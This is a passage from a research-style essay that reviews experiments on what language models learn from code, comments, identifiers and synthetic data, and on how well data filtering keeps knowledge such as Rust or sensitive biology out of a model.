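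In another test, a small classifier labeled the words of a sentence by part of speech, using only a model's activations. It scored an average of 12.5 points lower with RoBERTa's activations than with those of XLM-R, a model trained on many languages. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on the task, the gap shrank to 2.65 points. T5 beat a multilingual version of BERT on German and Portuguese, though those languages were in T5's training data only by accident.

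RoBERTa also did better on the languages it had seen more of. The rank correlation between its word-labelling accuracy and the amount of text in each language was 0.59 for the smaller version and 0.67 for the larger. Similarity to English mattered less. The correlation with the amount of text was weaker for BERT (0.31 to 0.34) and close to zero for T5 (0.13). Blevins and Zettlemoyer attribute this to the two models' vocabularies, which replace many characters from non-Latin scripts with a placeholder for unknown text. Among languages in the Latin alphabet, T5's correlation was 0.31.

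This is good evidence but not proof. Nobody retrained the models on purely English text to see whether the ability disappeared, which Blevins and Zettlemoyer call an obvious next step. They also doubt that anyone could produce such a corpus at this scale, since the programs that identify languages are imperfect. Labelling nouns and verbs is also much easier than working out what someone feels, and the classifier learned partly from labelled examples in each language. Still, the foreign-language shares were tiny compared with the share of ordinary language in a code corpus. The share of bug discussions in StarCoderBase's data is nine times the share of all foreign languages combined in RoBERTa's.

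Li and colleagues left the programming language Swift out of StarCoder's data by mistake, yet StarCoder solved about 23% of the Swift versions of the HumanEval problems, compared with 34% in Python. It may have generalised from similar languages. It may also have seen Swift in READMEs and bug discussions, where people paste code in any language. Leaving out a type of file doesn't guarantee that the model never sees its content.

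How often something appears in the data also affects whether a model remembers it. Taylor and colleagues measured this when they compared two ways of writing citations. They trained one model on papers that cited each work by its title and first author, and another on papers that used an arbitrary code of letters and numbers instead. Both models then had to name the paper that introduced each of 1,705 machine learning methods. For ResNet, an image recognition network, the right answer was "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition, He".

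| Times the corpus cites the paper | Correct, using titles | Correct, using codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 to 4 | 30.4% | 9.3% |
| 5 to 9 | 36.3% | 17.9% |
| 10 to 24 | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| 25 to 49 | 53.4% | 43.7% |
| 50 to 99 | 64.8% | 60.6% |
| 100 to 499 | 64.6% | 63.5% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 78.6% |

Titles are easier partly because a model can guess them, since a paper's title often contains the name of the method. For papers cited once, the title model made up a title 54.5% of the time, and some of its right answers may have been lucky guesses. A model can't guess an arbitrary code, so the right-hand column is a better measure of memory. It rises from almost nothing to almost four fifths. The last row probably covers very few methods, because 11 right answers out of 14 would give 78.6%, but the trend is clear without it.

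StarCoderBase could read English much better than it could answer questions about the world. This may be partly because every sentence in a bug report gives a model practice in English grammar, while most facts about history or psychology appear in code repositories rarely or never. By the same reasoning, a code model should learn common facts about daily life, such as that offices close at weekends, much more reliably than unusual ones.

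Larger models also learn more from rare mentions. On a related set of 644 methods and datasets, Galactica's accuracy rose from 7.0% for the smallest version to 32.0% for the 6.7-billion-parameter version and 51.9% for the largest, all trained on the same corpus. A large model could therefore learn a lot from an amount of ordinary language in technical data that teaches a small model almost nothing.

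### Removing the comments

Comments are the easiest kind of ordinary language to remove from technical data, because special symbols mark where they begin. Several groups have trained models with and without them, but only to test whether comments help with programming.

The SantaCoder experiment changed the share of comments but didn't remove them. Ben Allal and colleagues assumed that good code is well documented, so they dropped files in which comments made up less than 1% of the characters. They also dropped files with more than 80%, which tended to be of poor quality. The two rules removed a fifth of the data, mostly files with no comments. The team trained two models with 1.1 billion weights each, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The filter improved scores on HumanEval by up to 2 points, but on another set of programming problems it sometimes lowered the score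 for Java. When the models had to fill in a missing line of code, the filter raised accuracy from 42% to 44% in Python but lowered it by 2 points in Java and JavaScript.

BigCode kept the filter for the final version of SantaCoder, which shows that developers tend to favor comments even when they care only about code. The experiment can't show what a model would lose without comments, because the filtered corpus probably had a higher share of comments than the original.

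An older paper, *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020), did test the effect of removing comments. It introduced TransCoder, a system that translates functions between Java, C++ and Python. TransCoder's developers trained one version on code with comments and one on code without, then checked whether the translated functions gave the right results. When the system could propose 25 translations for each function, keeping the comments raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points in three of the six directions, such as from 89.1% to 91.6% for Java to C++. In the other three, the difference was 0.6 points or less. Comments may help a model match up the languages, because a comment like "sort by price" appears above similar functions in all of them. But on this task the system did almost as well without comments.

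Later studies varied whether code had comments in testing as well as in training. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) reports that models trained with comments were about two to three times better at fixing bugs when the faulty code included comments. Models trained without comments also fixed more bugs when comments were available, and the larger DeepSeek-Coder benefited most. The researchers interpret this as a sign that bigger models can use comments without having seen them before. But DeepSeek-Coder's original pretraining data was 13% natural language. If the researchers started from the released model, it had already learned to read comments, and only its last stage of training left them out.

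*Fine-Tuning Code Language Models to Detect Cross-Language Bugs* (2025) has the same limitation. It concerns bugs that arise when code in one programming language interacts with code in another. Most models improved after fine-tuning on code with comments, but CodeQwen1.5-7B's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.571 to 0.547, both close to chance.

Other researchers deleted comments only from the code in the prompt, without changing the models. *Inside Out* (2025) summarises their mixed results. Macke and Doyle found that wrong comments could substantially harm a model's performance, while missing ones made little difference. Liu and colleagues found that most models searched long stretches of code better without comments. Nikiema and colleagues found no significant effect from comments, but a strong one from descriptive variable names. These tests measure how a model uses comments in its prompt,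 so they can't show what it learned from the comments in its training data, which is what matters for knowledge about people.

### Changing the names

Identifiers are harder to remove than comments because a program needs a name for every variable, so researchers usually replace them with placeholders or random strings, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

The effect of removing meaningful names depends on the task. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), models had to recognise which known algorithm a piece of code implemented. With random names, they found 4 to 5 percentage points fewer of the right examples but raised fewer false alarms, possibly because a function called "sort" no longer misled them when it did something else. *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code* (2022) describes a test on PLBART, a model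 pretrained on code. Replacing identifiers with "var1", "var2" and so on hurt performance most on a task about variable names. On every other task, hiding the punctuation hurt more, so for most technical questions the model relied on the code's structure more than its words.

Two more recent studies test how far names shape a model's idea of what code is for. *When Names Disappear* (2025) removes meaningful names from programs without changing what the programs do. It builds on earlier work in which simple renaming caused large drops in performance. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) gives one piece of code the names from another. For example, a function that calculates tax might get its names from a chess program, and the experiment measures whether a model's description of the function moves towards chess. Both studies are about how well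 models understand code, but they rely on a model's ability to read identifiers as words, which is also what makes identifiers a possible source of knowledge about people.

The experiment closest to the one this subject needs removed language during pretraining. Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage Affect Downstream Logical...*, trained small models from scratch on about 200 million tokens each, going through the data three times. Some models learned from a single programming language, others from Wikipedia or web text. The researchers also made three altered versions of the Python data:

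- Comment-free: no comments or documentation strings.
- Comment-free and scrambled: the identifiers also swapped places, which destroyed the meaning of the code.
- Comment-free and randomised: random strings also replaced the identifiers.

The models then took two tests of simple reasoning, with three solved examples before each question. In FLD, they had to decide whether a list of facts proved a statement, disproved it or left it unknown. The other test was bAbI, the set of short stories that Li and colleagues also used.

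| Training data | FLD | bAbI |
|---|---|---|
| Python, unchanged | 34% | 5% |
| Comment-free | 23% | 4% |
| Comment-free and scrambled | 0% | 0% |
| Comment-free and randomised | 0% | 1% |

The FLD results don't show that the model learned to reason from the language in the code. FLD has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%, and the best model did no better than that. A model that scored 0% wasn't even guessing among the valid answers. In a published example, the model trained on unchanged Python answered with a single valid word, while the one trained on web text repeated the instructions over and over. The web text model scored 0% although it had read nothing but ordinary language, and the Wikipedia model scored 14%. The test therefore measured whether a model had learned to answer in the required format, and it can't show how much the models knew about English or about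 people.

Uchiyama and colleagues removed only the text that the program did not use, so the altered data still contained ordinary language, apparently including error messages and other text shown to users. Their models also had only 124 million weights, less than a hundredth as many as StarCoderBase, and learned from a corpus about 5,000 times smaller, so they could easily have missed things that a larger model would pick up.

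Uchiyama and colleagues used GLUE, a set of tasks about understanding English sentences, to test the models trained on unaltered code. On tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, these models scored similarly to models trained on text. The researchers caution that these tasks require common sense, which a model may struggle to learn from code alone. For models trained on the three altered versions of the code, they report only the reasoning tests.

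### The missing experiment

No experiment here compares what two large code models know about people when the models differ only in whether their training data included prose. Developers have tested large models such as StarCoderBase on general knowledge and stereotypes, but those models' training data was full of prose. Researchers who removed the prose used small models or technical tests.

In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained models with about 374 million weights on mixtures of web text and code. In one set of runs, the total was fixed at 132 billion tokens, and the share of code ranged from none to 90%. In the other, the amount of web text was fixed, and the researchers added code until it made up as much as half of the total. They trained five models on each mixture, starting from different random weights,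 to distinguish real effects from chance.

Petty and colleagues found that more code made their models better at arithmetic and at turning sentences into formal notation, but could make them worse at tasks that depend on grammar or on knowledge of the real world. So code, even with its comments, seems to be a poorer source of general knowledge than the web text it replaced. Petty and colleagues didn't clean the code, and they left the effect of removing comments to future work. They suspect it would be large, because comments pair an idea in English with the same idea in code.

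Computing time is not much of an obstacle at a modest size. Ben Allal and colleagues needed 3.1 days on 96 graphics processors for each of their SantaCoder test runs, and they did several. Training two such models, one with all the embedded language and one without, would take about a week on the same hardware. A pair as large as StarCoderBase would need far more computing time, and the SantaCoder result might not carry over to that size.

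If researchers removed the ordinary language from technical data and trained a model on the rest, its test scores would be hard to interpret. A model that had never seen a comment, a README or a bug report would probably fail any test written in English, even if it had learned something about people from the structure of the code. To find out whether it failed because it knew too little about people or too little English, researchers would need a test that doesn't depend on language, or would have to teach the same small amount of English to this model and to one trained on the full data before testing them.

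## What can a model learn about people from structure alone?

Even without comments or meaningful identifiers, a program that schedules hospital shifts might repeat a pattern of five ordinary days and two days with fewer staff. A model that learned to predict this program might learn that many people rest at weekends. Or it might only learn a skill, such as checking what happened seven steps earlier before predicting what comes next. That skill helps with reading any language, but it is not knowledge about people.

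If structure teaches content about people, developers of STEM AI can't keep a model ignorant of people by removing prose from its training data. If structure teaches only skills, the model stays ignorant until it is exposed to human language, though it may then learn about people faster than a model trained from scratch.

Content learned this way would be hard to detect, because a model that had never seen human language would fail any test written in English. Several research groups have trained models on data without human language, then given each model the same amount of human language and compared the results. These experiments detect skills much better than content, because the human language added at the end also teaches content.

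### Music, code and brackets before Spanish

In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Each network learned to predict one kind of data, such as piano music, Java code without comments, or Wikipedia articles in one of 12 languages. The researchers then froze the network and retrained only its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, on Spanish text, so it could learn what each Spanish word was like but not new ways of connecting words. Every word in every language got its own arbitrary number, so no Spanish word shared a number with an English word in a Java identifier.

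The table gives each network's perplexity on new Spanish text, where lower is better.

| First training data | Tokens (millions) | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, all equally common | 100 | 514 |
| Random words, as common as in Spanish | 100 | 493 |
| Piano music | 23 | 256 |
| Nested pairs | 100 | 171 |
| Flat pairs | 100 | 170 |
| Java without comments | 9.5 | 139 |
| Korean or Turkish | 100 | 118 |
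| English | 100 | 85 |
| Portuguese | 100 | 61 |
| Spanish | 100 | 52 |

Java did surprisingly well for such a small corpus. It closed more than half of the gap in average penalty per token between random words and Spanish, and music closed almost a third. Every human language did better than Java, including those least like Spanish.

The two artificial corpora help explain why. In both, every token appears twice, like an opening and a closing bracket. Pairs in the nested corpus sit inside one another, as in A B B A, while those in the flat corpus can cross, as in A B A B. The two corpora gave the same result, even though linguists often treat nesting as the central feature of human grammar. The benefit apparently came from learning that a token can depend on one particular earlier token.

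The comparison with random words probably exaggerates the benefit. A network trained on random words learns that earlier words are useless for prediction, and after the freeze it can't unlearn this. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky did not test a network with untrained weights, which would have shown how much of the gap came from this handicap.

In *Listen and Chant Before You Read*, Nomura (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on piano performances, then poetry, then prose. This lowered perplexity by 17.5% compared with starting from random weights. The poetry was in English, so not all of that gain came from structure, and the largest model had only about 400,000 weights. Music from a simple computer program worked as well as performances of Bach and Rachmaninoff, though it took about three times as much data, so what the model learned from music didn't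 depend on human composers.

### Nested sequences before English

Chiang and Lee (2020) ran a broader comparison in *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language*. They trained identical transformers with 110 million weights to fill in hidden tokens, as BERT does, each on a different kind of data. They then fine-tuned each model on eight English tasks from GLUE, this time letting all the weights change, and averaged the scores.

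Their artificial data came from a short program that keeps a pile of words. At each step, the program does one of two things:

- With probability 0.4, it draws a new word, writes it down and puts a copy on top of the pile.
- With probability 0.6, it takes the top word off the pile and writes it down again.

A program can generate text by drawing words and later removing them, most recent first, writing each word both times. If it draws "rain", draws "table", removes a word, draws "seven" and then removes two words, the result is "rain table table seven seven rain". The sequence means nothing, but a model can predict the second "rain" if it keeps track of which words have not yet been repeated.

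| Pretraining data | Average of eight tasks | Sentence similarity | Film review sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Amino acid sequences | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Java without comments | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Random tokens, all equally common | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Random tokens, as common as in English | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Artificial nested sequences | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
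| Kannada, a language of southern India | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| English | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Pretraining on the nested sequences worked almost as well as pretraining on Kannada, a human language. But about 60% of the gain over no pretraining came from sentence similarity, a task in which the model rates how close two sentences are in meaning. On this task, the nested sequences did as well as English. The other clear gains were also on tasks that compare two pieces of text, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. This makes sense, because a model that has learned to find the partner of an earlier word should more easily learn to notice which words two sentences share.

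The task closest to people's feelings is deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. English raised the score on this task from 0.83 to 0.88, but nested sequences and Kannada gave no benefit. The Kannada model was trained on about 160 megabytes of text written by people and presumably about them, yet its average score was only 0.01 above that of the nested sequences. These scores can reflect knowledge about people only if the model learned it in English, so they can't show whether structure taught any.

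The amino acid model might have failed because its vocabulary was too small. There are only about two dozen letters for amino acids, while the English tasks use thousands of words, so most of the model's embeddings had never been trained. To check this, Chiang and Lee generated nested sequences from smaller vocabularies. The average score was 0.66 with 5,000 words, 0.60 with 500 and 0.54 with 50, the same as without any pretraining. When they copied the 50-word model's trained embeddings over all the unused ones before fine-tuning, its score rose to 0.62. The same change did not help the amino acid model, so a small vocabulary was not the main reason for its failure. Protein sequences seem to teach little that helps with English.

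The low Java score is weaker evidence about code. The corpus had only 10 million tokens, one hundred-thousandth of StarCoderBase's training data, and judging by the training settings, the model went through it hundreds of times. By the end, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 97% on its training code but only 36% on new code, which means it had largely memorised the corpus. A model that memorises is under little pressure to learn general skills. When Chiang and Lee first retrained the embeddings on English Wikipedia, the Java model's score rose to 0.60, about the same as that of the model trained on random tokens drawn at English frequencies (0.61).

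All the corpora were tiny by current standards. Each score came from a single fine-tuning run, so gaps of one or two hundredths are too small to interpret. Every model except the English one saw English only in fine-tuning, which included about 67,000 labelled sentences for the film review task alone. Even the model with no pretraining reached 0.83 on that task.

### Mixing code into ordinary text

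A related question is whether adding code to a general model's training data improves its use of human language. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 470 million weights on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code across models from none to 100%. They tested language reasoning with tasks such as choosing a sensible ending for a sentence or working out whom a pronoun refers to, and world knowledge with two sets of factual questions, one from trivia quizzes.

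| Share of code in training | Reasoning, compared with no code | World knowledge, compared with no code |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.4% higher | 3.4% lower |
| 75% | About the same as at 25% | 31% lower |
| 100% | 18.3% lower | 86% lower |

The clearest evidence that reasoning skill can be separated from factual knowledge comes from a model trained only on code, which lost nearly all of its ability to answer factual questions but kept most of its reasoning score. Model size also affected knowledge more than reasoning. Models with 2.8 billion weights scored only 5% to 9% higher on reasoning than smaller models trained with the same recipe, but almost three times as high on world knowledge.

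The contrast is smaller than it looks from the percentages, though, because many reasoning tests offer a fixed set of answers, and a model can get some right by guessing. Suppose a text-only model scores 50% on tests where guessing gives 35%. A relative drop of 18.3% would take it to about 41%, and it would lose around 60% of its lead over guessing. Guessing earns almost nothing on trivia questions, so nearly all of a drop there is lost knowledge.

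The code-only model did not learn from structure alone either. Aryabumi and colleagues trained it on code from GitHub and do not describe removing the comments, so it had plenty of English to learn from. When they replaced 15% of the code with bug discussions, notebooks and Stack Exchange posts, the reasoning score rose by 6.3%. Replacing 10% of the code with artificially generated Python problems raised it by 9%. That gain could come from cleaner structure, but if a general language model wrote the problems, the code-only model may also have picked up some of that model's command of English from them.

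The order of training matters too. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion tokens of mostly text scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than one trained on 400 billion tokens of text. So code can partly replace text as preparation for language tasks, as long as plenty of text follows.

Petty and colleagues trained models on web text and code in varying proportions and found that code helped on tasks where the answer had to be in a strict form. One task was to turn sentences like "A hedgehog ate the cake" into logical notation. On the simpler version, for sentence structures that the model had not seen in training, the performance trend line rose by about 15 percentage points from no code to all code. In multiple-choice arithmetic, the benefit of code grew with the number of digits, but when code replaced text in the training data, the benefit peaked at 40% to 50% code.

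Several tasks that depend on ordinary language got worse with more code:

- Changing active sentences into passive ones.
- Finding what related words have in common, such as the idea of fire in "pyre" and "pyrotechnics".
- Answering general knowledge questions, such as how many legs horses have.
- Reasoning about fantasy stories, such as one in which the post office loses a soul on its way to the devil.
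- Implicatures, the test of indirect replies on which Galactica did so well.

These results were worse even when code was added to the same amount of web text, so reading less English doesn't explain them. The decline on Implicatures suggests that code doesn't teach a model what people mean when they avoid a direct answer. But the evidence for any single task is weak, because Petty and colleagues found most of these examples by searching a large collection for tasks that got worse, and some would get worse by chance. Across the whole collection, they found that code made results significantly more spread out and significantly improved the best quarter of them, but they found no significant drop in the worst quarter.

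### Did code teach models to reason step by step?

Language models often solve problems more reliably if they write out intermediate steps before answering. Fu, Peng and Khot suggested in 2022, according to Petty and colleagues, that training on code was at least partly responsible for this ability in OpenAI's models of the time. They had noticed that the ability improved from one generation of GPT-3 models to a later one that had more exposure to code. The idea is plausible, since a program breaks a task into steps and each step depends on earlier ones. But OpenAI had changed other things between the generations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of code.

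Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* by comparing a 2.6-billion-weight model trained on text and code with models trained on text alone. They concluded that code helped with step-by-step answers and with logical, legal and scientific reasoning. However, Petty and colleagues point out that the model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens and the others on about 26.5 billion, so the extra data could explain part of the improvement. The conjecture remains reasonable but unproven. Even if it is right, a model can apply this skill to a question about people only if it already has the relevant facts.

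### Larger models that start with synthetic data

Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether larger models learn language faster if they train briefly on synthetic data before ordinary pretraining. Researchers call this stage pre-pretraining. The data contains no words, so any benefit must come from its structure.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained models on sequences of brackets. A model with a billion weights then needed 33% fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy at predicting text, and it did better on a grammar test. Starting with random strings made the model worse, so the benefit came from the brackets rather than from extra training alone. In smaller models, the benefit peaked after roughly 30 million tokens of the best bracket language and then declined.

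*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained models on patterns on a small grid instead of brackets. Each cell is in one of ten states and changes at every step according to the states of its neighbours. The rule is different for each sequence, so the model must work it out from the earlier steps. After 164 million tokens, models with up to 3 billion weights had up to 6% lower perplexity on ordinary text and reached a given perplexity up to 1.6 times faster. This training helped more than adding 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

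The researchers then reset parts of the model after the synthetic stage to see where the benefit was stored. Most of it was in the attention layers, which let a model look back at earlier tokens. Keeping another part of the network, which tends to store facts and patterns specific to the data, made results on ordinary text worse. This fits the distinction between skill and content, since the model carried over a way of using earlier context.

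Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested models with up to 7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of ordinary training. Training on brackets first raised average scores on ten common tests by about one percentage point in most cases, and the gain persisted through longer training. They found no reliable improvement in grammar, but the models got better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text. Brackets and cellular automata, which require the model to find a specific earlier position, both helped, while a task that only required it to remember which tokens had appeared lowered the average by 7 points. Like the earlier experiments with flat pairs and nested sequences, this suggests that the useful skill is looking things up in what the model has just read. That skill would help it follow who did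 what in a story, and may be one reason why StarCoderBase read English better than its factual knowledge would suggest.

It is unclear whether even this benefit survives in a well-designed training run. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity from starting with cellular automata. When they changed how they randomly initialized the word embeddings, the ordinary model improved by 9.0% and the advantage of starting with automata disappeared. When both methods had the same computing budget, adding a synthetic stage never beat training only on text. It helped only as an addition to 50 or 100 million tokens of text, and the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. These tests measured how well the models predicted text, while Yamaguchi and colleagues relied on benchmark scores, so the two studies don't directly contradict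 each other. But Stern and colleagues mostly found no difference in benchmark averages either, except in some of their smallest experiments.

They also found that models quickly lose what they learn in the early stage. A model that started on code got worse at predicting code as soon as training on ordinary text began, even though the text contained many of the words that programmers use in comments and identifiers. Mixing a little code into every batch prevented this. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Procedural Pretraining*. They started models of up to 1.3 billion weights on simple algorithmic sequences, which made up 0.1% to 0.3% of the training data. The models then needed only 55% to 86% of the original data to reach the same level.

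### Has structure taught any model facts about people?

None of these experiments showed that a model learned facts about people from structure alone. The synthetic corpora couldn't teach such facts, because a random grid contains nothing about human life. Java code and music do contain traces of human habits, but the tests after training on them measured how well a model predicted Spanish or compared English sentences. Nobody checked whether a model trained on stripped code learned about weekends, wages or queues more easily than one trained on brackets.

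Researchers have also studied a related question in models trained on both text and code. According to Petty and colleagues, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared existing models in 2024 on tasks from cognitive psychology and concluded that training on code did not improve performance. This is weak evidence because the models differed in other ways. They also tested how models behave in psychology experiments, not how well models predict people's behavior.

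Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models with 3 billion weights on a corpus of 82% source code and 18% mathematics, with no web text. The code came from the collection behind StarCoder and included comments, so these models did not learn from structure alone either. But this is a rare case of models trained on a restricted corpus and then tested for common sense, including with SocialIQA, which asks how people would feel or react in everyday situations. Starting these models with brackets changed their average score by 0.2 points and lowered their common-sense score by 0.9, a drop within the normal variation during training. With web text in the corpus, brackets had raised the common-sense score by 1.8 points. It seems that skill in looking back through a text improves scores on such tests only if the model also learns from text about everyday life. The team has released its models, so others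 could compare how much the code-and-mathematics versions and those trained on web text learned about people.

Lee and colleagues hope eventually to pretrain a capable model on structure alone, using only synthetic data, and then teach it meaning from a small, carefully chosen set of texts. They describe replacing natural language in pretraining as an open problem. They mention earlier models trained only on cellular automata, but the developers of those models did not study whether this helped with language. If the plan worked, developers would have much more control over what a model learned about people, because all of it would come from texts they had selected.

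Training only on technical data would not guarantee that a model stays ignorant of people. Shah worried that a technical system could learn about people quickly once it had a reason to, and structure does seem to provide some of the skills it would need. The head start measured so far is modest, and much of it may come from poorly tuned comparison models. But the models studied were small, and all of them learned language by ordinary pretraining. A much stronger technical model that could search for information and reason about what it found might learn far faster, and none of these studies tested that.

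## Can restricted training keep knowledge about people out?

A developer who wants a code model that knows little about people can start with a sum. StarCoderBase trained on roughly 200 billion tokens of ordinary language. A filter's recall is the share of the unwanted material that it removes, so the amount that slips through is:

language left = language in the corpus × (1 − recall)

A filter with 99% recall would leave 2 billion tokens, and one with 99.9% recall would leave 200 million.

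### What slips through a filter

Children can learn a language from less than 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens. Language models usually need far more, but *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams trained models on at most about that much text. The best entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. So even a filter with 99.9% recall would miss more text than some good small models learned from.

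| Filter recall | Language left (tokens) | Similar amount |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 22 billion | The Wikipedia text Galactica read over all its passes (21 billion) |
| 99% | 2 billion | 15 times the BabyLM limit |
| 99.9% | 200 million | One and a half times the BabyLM limit |
| 99.99% | 20 million | The four sets of questions and conversations in Galactica's data that had little to do with science (17 million) |
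| 99.9999% | 200,000 | Slightly less than the stray code in the Rust experiment described below (259,000) |

These comparisons are rough because the contest used text like the language children hear, while a filter on code would leave scraps of sentences, mostly about software and scattered among 800 billion tokens of code. But even if only one leftover token in a hundred had anything to do with people's lives, a filter with 99.9% recall would still let through 2 million such tokens, about as much text as fifteen novels. Models can also learn from scattered text, as Blevins and Zettlemoyer found with foreign languages. Two billion tokens would be 0.25% of the remaining corpus, close to the share of foreign-language text in T5's data.

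Catching 99% is optimistic for a filter that has to classify text by topic. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a classifier trained to find medical text, the best version of which had an F1 of 0.894 on web pages. If its precision and recall were equal, it caught about 89% of the medical tokens. Lowering the threshold for labeling text as medical could raise the recall, but the filter would then remove more non-medical text.

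### Taking Rust away and giving it back

The most useful experiment on the effect of data left after filtering concerns a programming language rather than people. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on a general text corpus in which about 0.22% of the tokens came from documents containing Rust code. They trained a second model on the same corpus after filtering out Rust with a simple classifier, which read the first 512 tokens of each document and removed the document if they looked like Rust. The filter left about 3% of the Rust, or 259,000 tokens in a training run of 3.9 billion.

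They then tested both models on new Rust documents, at points where predicting the next token requires knowing the language. The filtered model was right 51.7% of the time and the unfiltered one 76.4%. They also gave both models 212 small programming tasks and collected ten answers to each task from each model. The filtered model's programs compiled, meaning they were accepted as valid Rust, 17.6% of the time, compared with 44.7% for the unfiltered model's.

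The stray 3% was probably not the main reason the filtered model could predict half of the Rust terms. Smaller models, with 20 million to 300 million weights, still predicted 39% to 45% of the terms after training on a corpus with every identified Rust document removed. Rust shares much of its vocabulary and layout with other programming languages, which were still in the corpus.

Marosi and Antal then continued training both models on the same 500 million tokens of unfiltered text, which contained about 1.1 million tokens of Rust.

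| Share of programs | Filtered model, before | Unfiltered model, before | Filtered model, after | Unfiltered model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 17.6% | 44.7% | 37.4% | 41.1% |
| Also gave the right results | 3.8% | 7.3% | 6.3% | 7.6% |

The gap in compiled programs shrank from 27 points to less than 4, partly because the unfiltered model's score dropped. The gap in predicting Rust terms closed faster. The filtered model made up half of it within 9.4 million tokens, only about 21,000 of them Rust. The unfiltered model had needed 450 million tokens from the start of its training to reach the same accuracy. Closing nine tenths of the gap took 341 million tokens, 13% of what the unfiltered model had needed to reach that accuracy.

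This comparison is too favorable to the filtered model because it leaves out the stray Rust that the model had already trained on. Counting those tokens, it had trained on 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model at the halfway point. Its ability to write working programs also recovered much more slowly than its vocabulary. After 126 million tokens, only 20% of its programs compiled, and most of the improvement came in the last 374 million. Each 7-billion-weight model was trained only once, so the exact figures could differ in a repeat.

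### Why stronger models need less specific data

Marosi and Antal conclude that general progress can substitute for data about a particular skill. In their clearest example, they trained chess models on games in which nobody was ever in check, then showed them new games up to the first check. The legal reply that the models ranked highest matched the human player's move 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all games. The games without checks had therefore taught the models nearly as much about choosing a good reply as the full set of games would have.

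Such models had not learned the rule that a player must get out of check. A related model received replies to check as input but was not trained to predict them, and it put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check. Once training included predicting these replies, the best models learned the rule with 0.1% to 0.8% of the tokens that a new model needed, or 3% to 7.5% including a warm-up stage.

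A good part of the trained models' advantage was specific to chess, rather than a general ability to learn new rules quickly. The researchers tested this by scrambling the labels of the moves in a fixed way, which made a false rule that was just as hard for a new model to learn. The trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the false rule as the real one.

They also derived a formula for how much a filter weakens a skill. Odds here are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one:

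odds with filter ÷ odds without filter = (f + τ) / (1 + τ)

Here f is the share of the skill's own examples that remain, and τ measures how much the rest of the corpus teaches the skill compared with the full set of those examples. In chess, τ was about 0.15 early in training and about 0.015 later. If the filter removes every example, the model has 13% of the normal odds early on and 1.5% later. If 3% of the examples get through, the figures are 16% and 4.4%. Filtering hurts the skill more as the model improves, but the examples that get through matter more too, since they raise the odds by a fifth early on and triple them later. The formula worked without adjustment for this chess rule and for capital cities in a model with 7 billion weights. For the other skills, the researchers had to fit it to the data.

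A model that was kept from learning to predict a fact can later learn it from few tokens. Marosi and Antal stopped a model from learning to predict a capital when the text had just mentioned its country, though the model still read the names. They removed the restriction at several points in training and counted the tokens the model then needed to reach a set accuracy. Midway through training, it needed 15% as many tokens as a normal model had needed. This fell to 11% later and 1.8% at the end. A repeat with different random starting weights gave 22%, 12% and 1.1%. At the end of training, the model needed 12 times as many tokens to learn shuffled pairs of capitals and countries as real ones, so it had picked up something about the real pairs. This test is easier for the model than full removal, because the model could still see which cities appeared near which countries.

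### Removing sensitive subjects

Other researchers have removed subjects that people could misuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens after removing documents on a potentially dangerous area of biology. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, or 8% to 9% of all documents. They deliberately removed too much rather than too little, and found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

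The filtered models scored near chance on cloze-format questions about the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens about the subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the suppression in the comparison models.

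This seems to conflict with the Rust result, where about a million tokens restored most of the skill. Marosi and Antal point out that 305 million tokens is 0.055% of the biology models' pretraining data, while their own model received up to 13%. The subjects also differ. A model that knows other programming languages already has most of what it needs for Rust, but exam questions about a specialised science depend on facts that a model can't work out from related subjects.

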